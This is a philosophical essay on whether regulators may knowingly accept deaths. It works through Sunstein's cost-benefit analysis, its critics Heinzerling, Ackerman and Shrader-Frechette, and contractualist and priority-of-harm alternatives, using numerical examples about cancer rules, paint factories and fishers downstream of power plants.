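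Personal morality still applies to the officials who run a state. An inspector who takes a bribe to ignore a broken filter cannot excuse herself by saying that she works for the government. An honest official may have a better defence than the state does. If the legislature has ordered her to license any plant with the required filter, she may have no right to refuse a licence on the grounds that four people will still die each year. The legislature must then explain why it accepted those deaths.

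## Weighing deaths against costs

Even if foreseeing deaths does not make a decision wrong, officials need a way to tell acceptable deaths from unacceptable ones. Sunstein's conditions, that the deaths be relatively few and the activity generally desirable, are too loose to settle a dispute about a particular power plant. In practice he relies on cost-benefit analysis, which officials normally apply to precautions one at a time. Under this test, if an agency does not require a filter, society may accept the deaths it would have prevented if the filter costs more than it is worth, but not otherwise.

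This test fits Sunstein's view of moral heuristics. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he argues that the best reason to use cost-benefit analysis is that it corrects predictable errors of judgment. For example, people react strongly to some dangers, and often see the benefits of a regulation but not its costs. An official who has to write down both is less likely to overlook the costs. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to decide by it alone.

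### How binding the answer is

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein (2005) describes several ways an agency could use the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The agency could treat the result as binding and regulate only when the benefits exceed the costs. It could treat the result as a presumption and depart from it for a good reason, such as a large gain to poor people. Or it could consider the result alongside whatever else seems relevant. Sunstein in effect treats the result as a presumption. He offers only a "qualified defense" of the method, concluding that it does not tell regulators everything they need to know, but that without it they will know far too little.

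American practice was similar when Sunstein worked in the White House. As he explains in *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), a presidential order required the benefits of a regulation to "justify" its costs, unless the law said otherwise. The order also let agencies consider values that are hard to quantify, such as human dignity. So a rule could go ahead even if its measured benefits alone didn't justify its costs, though Sunstein warns that an agency would find such a rule hard to defend.

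This reverses the burden of proof set by the presumption against knowingly causing death, so anyone who wants to prevent deaths at a cost above the official value has to justify doing so.

### A rule that fails by $8 million

One of Sunstein's examples is a regulation that would cost $200 million a year and prevent twenty-four deaths from cancer. The agency values each death prevented at $8 million, so the annual benefits are

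24 × $8 million = $192 million

and the rule fails by $8 million. If the result were binding, the agency would have to let the twenty-four people die. But the rule would break even if it prevented one more death a year, or if the agency raised its value by about 4 per cent.

| Change to the example | Annual benefits | Result against costs of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | Fails by $8 million |
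| Each death valued 10% higher because it is from cancer | $211.2 million | Passes by $11.2 million |
| Each death valued at $9.1 million | $218.4 million | Passes by $18.4 million |
| The rule also prevents 31 cases of chronic bronchitis, at $260,000 each | $200.06 million | Just passes |
| The deaths would occur twenty years later, discounted at 7% a year | About $50 million | Fails by about $150 million |

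Sunstein himself suggests the 10 per cent increase. People may be willing to pay more to avoid cancer than a sudden death, and he thinks an agency may at least show what difference such a premium would make. A Cato Institute review of his book *Valuing Life*, which uses the same example, raises the question of whether this gives different deaths different values. It does, and Sunstein accepts that a single value for every kind of risk is crude.

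But the same review describes an experiment that casts doubt on the premium. Sunstein and a colleague asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk. Students given a gruesome description of the cancer would pay an average of $211.67 to eliminate a risk of one in a million, and $250 to eliminate a risk ten times as large. These amounts imply values of about $212 million and $25 million per life. There were only sixty-seven students, so the figures themselves mean little. But if fear makes people ignore the size of a risk, a cancer premium might introduce the kind of error that Sunstein wants cost-benefit analysis to correct.

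The number of deaths may be even less certain than their value. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limit on arsenic in drinking water, it predicted the change would prevent about 25 deaths. According to Sunstein, the same evidence could have supported any number from 6 to 110. With that much uncertainty, the benefits of the rule in the example could range from $48 million to $880 million. He thinks agencies should publish the whole range, which would show that a shortfall of $8 million means very little.

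An agency must also compare different versions of a rule, and even Sunstein slips here. He imagines one version that costs $200 million and saves fifty-one lives, and a stricter one that costs $300 million and saves sixty. At $7 million per life, he says, the stricter version has much higher net benefits. In fact its net benefits are lower:

51 × $7 million − $200 million = $157 million

60 × $7 million − $300 million = $120 million

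The stricter version saves nine more lives for another $100 million, or about $11 million each. Both versions pass the test, but if a life is valued at $7 million, the agency should choose the cheaper one and accept nine deaths it could have prevented.

### Current values and recent changes

By 2025 the Department of Transportation had raised the value it assigns to preventing one death from $9.1 million to more than $13 million. At $13 million, preventing twenty-four deaths would be worth $312 million. Some of the increase is inflation, which would also have raised the cost of the rule to perhaps $270 million, but the benefits would still exceed the cost.

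Other changes have made it harder for some rules to pass. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis and restore the 2003 version. The 2023 guidance discounted future benefits at 2 per cent a year, while the 2003 version uses 3 and 7 per cent. If the twenty-four deaths were twenty years away, preventing them would be worth about $129 million today at 2 per cent, but about $50 million at 7 per cent.

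In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Coal plants emit fine particles, so the agency could now calculate the cost of a filter without putting a dollar value on the lives it would save. Officials could still count those lives as an unquantified benefit. But if they looked only at the dollar totals, they would be giving the deaths no weight, which uncertainty about the number of deaths does not justify.

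### The case in *Priceless*

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that putting a price on lives is a mistake, because lives are not commodities and the price hides moral and political choices inside a technical calculation. They ask whether a company or agency should be pardoned for putting people in danger if it spends $6.1 million, the figure the EPA was using at the time, on safety for each expected death. In his 2005 article on moral heuristics, Sunstein cited this question as an appeal to quick intuition.

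Ackerman and Heinzerling also doubt that the figure measures what it is supposed to. It comes largely from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, but many workers know little about the dangers or have no better job to go to. Some studies find that non-union workers receive far less for taking risks than union members, and black workers less than white workers. A low wage for dangerous work may therefore show only that the worker had little bargaining power. Wage studies also leave out what people would pay to protect others, such as their children.

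They also think it reasonable for people to fear some risks more than others that kill just as many. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people but caused much more alarm than road accidents, which killed some 43,500 Americans a year. People worry more about dangers they have not chosen and cannot control. Someone who thinks this way might accept road deaths but object to deaths from a coal plant.

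Ackerman and Heinzerling would replace cost-benefit analysis with a precautionary approach. They would have governments act against serious threats before the science is settled, give particular attention to the worst possible outcomes, and err toward spending too much on protection.

### Sunstein's replies

In *Your Money or Your Life*, his review of the book for The New Republic, Sunstein objected that a regulator still has to decide how much precaution to take. A very strict limit on arsenic might, for example, cost $900 million a year and prevent five deaths, which is $180 million per death. Some households would pay $600 a year more for water. For the same money, a government could pay for four and a half rules like the one in the cancer example and prevent 108 deaths.

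Ackerman and Heinzerling answer that there is no evidence the country has reached the limit of what it can or should spend on protection. They are right that rejecting the arsenic rule would not automatically pay for a better one. But someone has to pay the $600, and a poor family might otherwise spend it on food or medicine. Sunstein is right that a cost imposed on "polluters" often reaches consumers and workers.

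He also cites research suggesting that expensive regulation can itself cause deaths by making people poorer. One estimate is one death for every $15 million spent, and another is one for every $7 million. The $200 million cancer rule would then cause about thirteen deaths at the first rate or twenty-nine at the second, compared with the twenty-four it prevents. Sunstein admits that people reasonably dispute these estimates, and Ackerman and Heinzerling are among those who dispute them. An analyst who had already counted the $200 million as a cost would also have to avoid counting the same harm twice.

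Sunstein's strongest reply is that a government that refuses to put a value on life still behaves as if it had set one. No one proposes to remove all carbon monoxide from the air, because that would mean giving up most cars. Wherever the government sets the limit, it has decided that preventing further deaths would cost too much, and he thinks it should say so. An explicit value can also lead to more regulation, as when cost-benefit studies helped to get lead out of petrol.

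But a limit on spending to save lives is not quite the same as a price on a life. Parents who cannot afford a safer car, for example, have not decided what their child is worth. Ackerman and Heinzerling could accept that every government stops spending somewhere and still deny that workers' wages show where it should stop.

Sunstein answers the question about being pardoned by saying that most environmental problems come from nature or from useful things like cars and electricity, and do not involve "evildoers or sins". That is fair for a risk such as naturally occurring arsenic in water, but for a coal plant it comes close to assuming that the company does nothing wrong, which Heinzerling denies.

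Sunstein has a better answer in the longer essay. A company that harms people intentionally, recklessly or negligently should pay damages, however little the victims would have paid to avoid the risk. The law might also make companies pay for harm when they are not at fault. So a company that has done enough to prevent deaths under the test, by spending $6.1 million per life, may still owe compensation to the families of those who die. But compensation will not satisfy anyone who thinks the company had no right to kill these people.

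The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objects to what she calls Sunstein's "free-market environmentalism", which bases environmental decisions on cost-benefit analysis and on saving the most lives for the least money. On this view, people who reject the results are emotional or irrational, and the overregulation they demand destroys jobs and causes deaths. She has long argued that ordinary people can have good reasons to reject a risk that experts find acceptable, because they also care about whether anyone consented to it and whether it is fair.

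Suppose an agency has $50 million and can save either ten people from a factory's poison or twelve mountaineers from avalanches. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, it should choose the mountaineers. Someone could understand these numbers and still think the agency should stop the poisoning first. Sunstein could account for this by putting a higher value on preventing deaths from risks that people did not choose. But if the agency could save twenty mountaineers instead of twelve, that higher value might not be enough to favor stopping the poisoning, and Shrader-Frechette could say that the requirement of consent should not be traded away for any benefit.

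### When the people protected do not pay

Sunstein's defence of willingness to pay is strongest when the people a rule protects also pay for it. Suppose everyone in a town would pay at most $60 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death from their water. If removing it adds $100 to each water bill, a rule requiring its removal forces them to buy something they would refuse at that price. Sunstein thinks this makes them worse off and fails to respect their choices. The argument is strong as long as they understand the risk.

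The case for a cost-benefit test is weaker when the people a rule protects pay only part of its cost. Suppose each of them would pay up to $80 for a protection that costs $100 per person, but has to pay only $70. The rule leaves each of them $10 better off and costs other people $30 per person protected. It fails the test because the net loss is $20 per person protected. Sunstein says such a rule may still be justified, especially if the people it protects are poor. He adds that much air pollution regulation is of this kind.

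So Sunstein's best argument for using people's willingness to pay does not apply to a coal plant whose owner and customers would pay for most of the filter. It applies better to the car company, since buyers pay for safety in the price of the car. But the buyers would have to know about the danger, and a pedestrian hit by the car did not choose how safe it was.

Sunstein also accepts that people have a right not to face very large risks. If pollution gave poor people a one in twenty chance of dying each year, the government should act even if they would pay only $1 for protection that costs $5. He does not say how large a risk must be for the right to apply. For small risks, he argues that people should be free to give up the right for a price they find acceptable. This makes sense for the townspeople and their water, but the people downwind of a coal plant have not agreed to give up anything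 or been offered a price.

Sunstein also concedes that when regulators cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they may do better to guard against the worst outcome, provided the cost is not enormous. And he says that a democracy should not decide how much racial discrimination to allow by asking what people would pay for it, because such questions call for public debate about values. Heinzerling could argue that the same is true of knowing killing. Sunstein would answer that people accept small risks for money all the time. But those people are usually deciding about risks to themselves rather than to a neighbour.

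### Permits and stigma

A similar dispute arises when governments let companies buy and sell the right to pollute. Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tons of soot a year, and the government wants to halve the total. The first can reduce its emissions for $100 a ton and the second for $500. If each has to cut 50 tons, the total cost is $30,000. If the government instead gives each station permits for 50 tons and lets them trade, the first can eliminate all its soot and sell its permits to the second. This achieves the same total reduction for $10,000.

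In 1997 the political theorist Michael Sandel objected that such schemes remove the stigma that pollution deserves. He argued that a fine marks a company's conduct as wrong, whereas a fee is just another business expense, like wages or rent. He also opposed letting solo drivers pay to use carpool lanes.

Sunstein thinks Sandel misapplies a good rule, that people should not be able to pay for permission to do wrong. Nobody should be able to buy a licence to commit assault, because the right amount of assault is none. But some pollution is a by-product of useful things like cars and power stations, so Sunstein says pollution as such is not wrong. He makes an exception for pollution that inflicts harm intentionally or recklessly.

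This partly assumes what is in dispute. Sandel thinks that polluting is at least sometimes a wrong for which a company deserves blame, and Sunstein disagrees mainly because the activities that cause pollution are useful. Their usefulness does show that the right amount of pollution is not zero, but a company may still deserve blame for some of the tons it emits within the limit, particularly if it could avoid them cheaply. And if Heinzerling is right that deadly pollution is knowing killing, it is much more like assault than Sunstein allows.

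Sandel does not need to claim that all pollution is wrong. Suppose that in a drought a town lets each household water its garden one evening a week, and a rich man pays six neighbours to leave theirs dry so that he can water his every night. The town uses no more water than before, and watering a garden is not wrong. Some people would still feel that he had bought his way out of a shared sacrifice. Sunstein's reply does not address this complaint.

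But the complaint is not very strong when lives are at stake. If the money saved by trading paid for a lower limit on soot, fewer people would die, and it would be hard to justify letting more people die to preserve the stigma. However, the argument for trading depends on where the soot goes. If the second power station is beside a city and the first is in a desert, the trade could kill more people even though the total amount of soot is the same.

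### Counting disapproval as a cost

Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that cost-benefit analysis should often include people's moral objections. They imagine a man, Sam, who is unhappy when fishing nets kill dolphins. A rule that protects dolphins makes his life better, and they think the best measure of his gain is what he would pay for the rule. American regulators did something similar when deciding on a rule against prison rape. They relied on a survey in which people outside prison were willing to pay more than $300,000 to prevent one case.

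The same method could apply to knowing killing. Suppose sixteen million Americans are upset that the government would let twenty-four people die of cancer to save $200 million, and each would pay 50 cents a year to prevent it. Together they would pay $8 million, exactly the amount by which the rule's benefits fell short of its costs.

This would answer critics who complain that analysts ignore what the public cares about, but not Heinzerling, who objects to what happens to the twenty-four people rather than to how everyone else feels about it. If the sixteen million stopped caring, the benefits of the rule would fall back to $192 million, but the deaths would be no less wrong. Posner and Sunstein accept the same point about dolphins. They distinguish the moral effect of killing dolphins from the effect on the welfare of people like Sam, and say that their moral value does not depend on how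 many people care about them.

They also count people's commitments only when violating them makes those people worse off. If a juror believes that a company should never trade lives for money but isn't upset when one does, her belief would add nothing to the total. Her neighbour's distress at the news would count, even if the neighbour had never thought about the question.

A government could also reduce the cost by keeping the deaths secret. Sam cannot be upset about dolphins he never hears of, and the public is more likely to be upset about twenty-four deaths if the agency publishes its forecast. Secrecy or a soothing advertising campaign could therefore improve the calculated result without saving anyone. Posner and Sunstein favour openness and would presumably reject such a policy, but they would need a reason other than public distress, which the policy reduces.

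Weighing deaths against costs also requires deciding whether to count feelings that Sunstein regards as mistaken, such as horror at a company that knowingly causes a few deaths. A strict welfarist, who cares only about how well people's lives go, would count them because mistaken feelings can still make someone miserable. But Adler and Posner, in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reject the idea that government should try to satisfy every preference people have.

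Posner and Sunstein would exclude commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, such as a wish for racial segregation. They would also ignore very general attitudes, such as distress that regulation exists at all, because counting them would make the analysis unmanageable. A general horror of foreseeable deaths might be excluded for the same reason, since it would apply to almost every road and power station.

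They admit that asking what morality requires is more natural than asking what people would pay for it, and accept that moral arguments may override the analysis where the law permits. An agency could therefore add $8 million for public distress and still have to decide whether letting the twenty-four people die would wrong them.

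## Whether the risk can be justified to those who bear it

Some critics agree with Sunstein that people may do things that will foreseeably cause deaths, but deny that this is permissible because the total benefits outweigh the harms. Their best-known example is Scanlon's, in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed and he is getting painful electric shocks, but the station can free him only by going off the air for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so at once, however many people are watching.

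*Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs* (Simons 2007) discusses a harsher version by the legal scholar Gregory Keating. The technician will die unless the station interrupts the match for half an hour, and a billion people are watching. If each viewer would pay two cents not to miss anything, the total is $20 million. That is twice the $10 million used here for a statistical life, so an analyst who compared only these figures would let the technician die.

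Most people find this appalling, but the philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that they accept a similar trade on the roads. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, and the main argument against it is convenience, yet hardly anyone thinks we are obliged to adopt it. Norcross concludes that killing an innocent person must also be justified if it prevents enough headaches. Anyone who wants to rescue the technician and keep the highways as they are has to find a difference between the two cases.

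### A right against risk

Perhaps the technician has a right that the viewers' convenience cannot outweigh. Thomson formulated the "Risk Thesis", which holds that we have claims against other people that they not impose risks of harm on us. Waisman cites it alongside the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks everyone has such a right but that other considerations can override it. The right must sometimes be overridden, because driving a car or heating a house puts other people at risk, and an absolute right would forbid both.

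One could limit the right to risks above a certain size. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, and doubted that the natural-rights tradition had a principled way to draw the line. If the line were one in a million, an activity that exposed 300 million people to a slightly smaller risk of death would need no justification, even though it would kill nearly 300 of them.

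Any such limit may also be too strict. The legal scholar Richard Wright argued that even emergency vehicles must not impose significant risks on the public. Simons replied that a fire engine hurrying to a fire is bound to be much more dangerous than one driven slowly, however careful the driver is.

Nozick proposed that people may prohibit some risky acts if they compensate those whom the prohibition seriously disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called this solution "radically mistaken". A duty to compensate the epileptic gives us no way to decide which drivers are too dangerous to allow on the road.

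Hansson looks instead at what people get in return. You may expose me to the risks of your driving because I may expose you to the risks of mine, and we can both travel more easily. Waisman finds two justifications here, a tacit agreement and a shared benefit. The agreement seems doubtful, since a child on the pavement has agreed to nothing and an adult can hardly avoid living near roads. Most people do benefit, though, and that justification doesn't require them to have agreed to the risk.

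### One person at a time

Scanlon's contractualism makes the idea of justifying a risk to each person more exact. On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare individuals' complaints one at a time. A person cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

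Scanlon does not allow complaints to be added together, because no single person suffers the sum. He therefore compares Jones's hour of agony with one viewer's loss of fifteen minutes of football, however many other viewers there are.

A ban on adding up people's complaints can also give strange results. Simons imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of two islands. On the first, five people will each lose a limb. On the second, one person will lose a limb and have a mild headache. If complaints are compared one at a time, the person with the headache has the strongest, yet it would be absurd to save him and let five others lose their limbs.

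A contractualist also has to decide whether to compare complaints ex ante or ex post. Suppose that every summer mosquitoes give each of a city's million residents a week of fever. Spraying from the air would prevent the fever, but one resident has a fatal allergy to the spray, and no test can identify that person. Each resident would pay $300 to avoid the fever. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one in a million risk of death is equivalent to losing $10.

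| When we compare complaints | Strongest complaint against spraying | Strongest complaint against not spraying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | A one in a million risk of death, equivalent to $10 | A week of fever, equivalent to $300 | Spray |
| Ex post | Death | A week of fever | Do not spray |

Before the spraying, every resident can expect to be $290 better off from it, so nobody has a good reason to object ex ante. But one resident dies, and ex post a million weeks of fever cannot be added up to outweigh her death.

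### Before or after

Scanlon originally favoured the ex post comparison. He worried about a policy of picking a few people at random and forcing them to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments for everyone else's benefit. Before the draw, each person's chance of being picked might be tiny and the expected benefit large. If we discount the victims' complaint by that chance, it becomes almost negligible.

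But the ex post comparison seems to rule out most of modern life. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued that it would forbid air travel, because planes sometimes crash and kill people on the ground, whose deaths are far worse than any one passenger's missed trip. Scanlon suggested that building projects are acceptable partly because the builders take precautions and the workers can refuse the risk. This may justify the risk to workers, but people under a flight path have not agreed to theirs, and some will die even if the airline is careful. Scanlon accepted that his view seemed to condemn fast driving and construction, and called his treatment of aggregation the least satisfactory part of his book.

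Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante comparison, as do the philosophers Aaron James and Rahul Kumar. Frick deals with the medical experiments by requiring each stage of a plan to be justifiable when someone has to carry it out. After the draw, the doctors would have to strap down a particular person who now has everything to lose, and they could not justify that to him. Spraying the city has no such stage, because nobody has to do anything to the woman with the allergy once the planes have flown. The same is true of a highway once it is open.

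The case is less clear if the city learns which woman the spraying would kill. Suppose a laboratory identifies her the day before, and she is too ill to be moved or protected. The spraying would now be certain to kill her, so the ex ante comparison rules it out, even though it would kill the same number of people as before. Officials could apparently keep the programme permissible by not reading the laboratory's result.

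Some contractualists would avoid this by using people's objective chances, whatever the officials know. But the woman had the allergy all along, so her objective chance of dying was never one in a million, and the spraying would be wrong even if nobody could have identified her. Running many power stations might also be wrong on this view, if the people their soot kills are mostly those whose hearts and lungs were already weak.

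Simons gives another awkward case, in which a World Cup broadcast will fail unless the station sends an electronic signal that will make one of the billion television sets explode and kill a viewer. He thinks sending it is hardly permissible, even though every possible victim is also enjoying the match. Yet a one in a billion risk of death is equivalent to only one cent, and most fans would gladly accept it. At the National Safety Council's rate, driving 160 yards carries about the same risk, and nobody would blame a fan for driving that far to watch the match with friends. On the ex ante comparison, then, the station may send the signal. It must still rescue the trapped technician, because he is not facing a one in a billion risk. This distinguishes the technician's case from the highway case, though people who are horrified by the exploding television will think the comparison leaves something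 out.

Many people think society should compensate the victims of useful but risky activities, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why. If spraying was a good bet for the woman who died, it is hard to see what complaint her family has. One answer is that all the residents would have wanted insurance. A $10 million fund for her family would cost each resident $10 and still leave everyone much better off. But this answer works only if the people who pay are also the people at risk.

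Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concluded that many contractualist alternatives to adding up costs and benefits are aggregation under another name. She has a point in the mosquito example, since a cost-benefit analyst would also approve the spraying, which has benefits of $300 million and a cost of $10 million. The two methods agree there because everyone in the city has the same risk and the same benefit, but they can disagree when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit.

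### Keating's priority for avoiding harm

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) rejects the idea that it is, a phrase he takes from Fried, and argues that avoiding serious harm has priority over providing benefits. Death or disability stops people from pursuing almost any aim, while few benefits add nearly as much to what they can do. An unwanted benefit may even get in the way of their aims. If I make it impossible for you to avoid hearing me play Mozart, I have taken control of your time and attention.

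American law contains two standards that fit this view. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires a reasonable certainty that pesticide residues on food will harm nobody, whatever that costs. The Clean Air Act requires the greatest reduction in hazardous air pollutants that the EPA considers achievable, taking cost into account. Under this second standard, which Keating calls feasible risk reduction, an industry must reduce a significant risk until it is no longer significant, or until going further would threaten the industry's survival.

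Suppose fumes from a group of paint factories kill forty people a year. The industry could spend about $300 million a year on safety before factories began to close. Each precaution in the table includes those above it.

| Precaution | Total cost per year | Deaths remaining | Cost of each further death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 | – |
| Scrubbers | $60 million | 20 | $3 million |
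| Scrubbers and filters | $124 million | 12 | $8 million |
| Sealed machinery | $284 million | 4 | $20 million |
| Complete enclosure | $684 million | 0 | $100 million |

A cost-benefit analyst who valued each life at $10 million would require only filters, accepting twelve deaths a year. Keating's feasibility standard would also require sealed machinery if the remaining risk was significant, reducing deaths to four. A standard that required safety at any cost might close the factories.

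Sealing the machinery costs an extra $160 million a year. If eighty million people buy the paint, each pays $2 more, and Keating would deny that many such small savings can justify eight deaths. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* says that only gains of comparable value can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. Cheaper paint is not comparable in value to a life, though the survival of a major industry might be.

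An economist could reply, as with the arsenic limit, that the money might save more lives elsewhere. At $5 million per life, $160 million would pay for road barriers that save thirty-two people, though nobody would have to spend the paint buyers' savings that way. The higher price might also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites two disputed estimates of this effect, which imply that $160 million in extra costs would cause about eleven or twenty-three deaths.

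If the extra cost kills eleven people, someone who gives priority to avoiding death can hardly ignore those deaths. Keating could say that the factories would be poisoning eight people, whereas nobody poisons those who die because paint costs more. He would then be relying on how the deaths come about, not only on how bad it is to die.

Two safety concerns can also conflict more directly. Simons uses an example from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* in which a motorist keeps watching the fields for straying animals and so pays less attention to the road. Giving priority to avoiding harm doesn't settle where she should look, because people may be hurt either way.

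The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that the feasibility standard has no defensible moral basis. It does make people's protection depend on the finances of whoever endangers them. A very profitable industry might have to spend $50 million to prevent one death, while a failing one could leave out a $2 million precaution that would bankrupt it. The failing industry's neighbours would then be worse protected than under cost-benefit analysis, and its losses would be little comfort to them.

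### The driver and the neighbour

If the thirty-mile highway has forty thousand regular users, each bears a yearly risk equivalent to a $500 cost. If the road saves each of them twenty minutes on 250 days a year, and they value their time at $15 an hour, each gains $1,250. So the agency can tell every regular user, including the two who will die this year, that the time they could expect to save was worth the risk.

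It can also justify leaving out the $30 million barrier if the users would have to pay for it through tolls. Like the townspeople with their water, they would each be paying $750 for protection worth $500 to them.

Waisman argues that people who live near a source of pollution are in a different position. His main example is the wastewater of steam-driven power plants, which contains lead, arsenic and mercury. These metals build up in fish, and people who catch their own food may eat a lot of fish. In 2015 the EPA set stricter limits, which would cost $479.5 million a year and add $1.42 to the average household's annual electricity bill. The middle estimate of the benefits was $463 million a year, so the rule failed a cost-benefit test, but the Clean Water Act required the agency to apply standards based on the available technology.

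The EPA studied how the rule would affect poor families and minorities, but not whether the people eating the fish used the plants' electricity or would pay for the cleaner water.

Waisman thinks both questions matter and explains why with a simplified case. Pollution gives each of 100,000 fishers a one in 50,000 risk of death. The power plants could halve that risk for $12 million, which would prevent one expected death. The cost would fall on 100,000 electricity customers, none of them fishers, who would pay $120 each. At $10 million per life, a rule requiring the reduction would fail a cost-benefit test by $2 million.

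Waisman does not conclude that the plants should close, because someone who never buys power from a particular plant still gains from living in a society with electricity. If a fisher would pay $5,000 a year for those gains and $1,000 to avoid the risk, he is $4,000 better off with both the gains and the risk than with neither. But this justifies only the risk that the industry can't avoid. If the plants leave out the $12 million precaution, each customer saves $120, while the fishers face a greater chance of dying and gain nothing. Waisman thinks a saving of $2 million is far too small to override the fishers' right not to be put at risk, and he would require the plants to take every feasible precaution.

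A contractualist could still defend the customers. Each customer would pay $120, while each fisher would gain protection worth $100, so the customers have the stronger complaint. Waisman answers by spreading the same $12 million over a million customers. Each now pays $12, so the fishers have the stronger complaint, but cost-benefit analysis still rejects the rule because it compares totals rather than individuals.

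The fishing example may also show why we need to add up gains and losses across people. If we compare only individuals, a rule that cost each of 300 million Americans $99 would be justified, because each fisher's gain is worth $100. The country would spend $29.7 billion to prevent one expected death. A few hundred rules like this would use up everyone's income, even though no one's complaint about a single payment would be stronger than a fisher's complaint about the risk. Waisman treats the comparison of individuals as one consideration among several, which seems wise.

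Simons suggests a compromise that still adds up costs and benefits but gives more weight to people who do not benefit from the activity. The owner of a sports ground might owe more protection to passers-by than to spectators, who came to enjoy the game. If we count the fishers' safety double, preventing one of their deaths is worth $20 million, and the $12 million rule passes easily. Simons admits that it is hard to say how much extra weight is right. But any extra weight would treat the fishers differently from drivers who pay for their own barriers.

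It is also hard to say who benefits, because everyone is sometimes a driver and sometimes a pedestrian, and a man who lives near one factory buys goods from others. One could argue that each person's risks and benefits even out across activities, so that choosing policies by their total benefits and harms gives everyone the best prospects. Simons thinks this goes too far, because it would let the television station tell its dying technician that he had benefited from the policy in other ways. But if we describe the activity too narrowly, we would have to ban a meat plant because the people downstream are vegetarians. Waisman would defend the plant on the grounds that banning every such activity would disrupt the economy and hurt those people too. He accepts that this defense depends on how many industries endanger people who get nothing from them, which he has not established.

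Sunstein should not treat highways and coal plants alike, at least when deciding how much safety to require. People at risk from a highway are also not all in the same position. A child whose street has become a short cut to the new road is more like a fisher than a commuter. Conversely, someone who lives beside a coal plant, works there and heats his house with its power has much in common with the commuter. Similarly, children who breathe cigarette smoke get none of the pleasure that smokers do.

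Sunstein partly recognises this when he sets aside cases in which the rich benefit and the poor bear the costs. Such cases would be even harder to defend if officials valued lives by income. The judge Richard Posner admitted that his own theory of wealth maximisation implied that people should feel free to drive faster in poor neighbourhoods. American agencies avoid this by using the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor victims. But companies can still build their plants where land is cheap, and then the risks do not even out, because the same families live near several plants.

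Sunstein's concession is also too narrow, because it is only about wealth. The fishers' complaint is that they are risking their lives to save other people $120. They would have the same complaint if they were rich and fished for pleasure, although they could then afford to buy their fish elsewhere.
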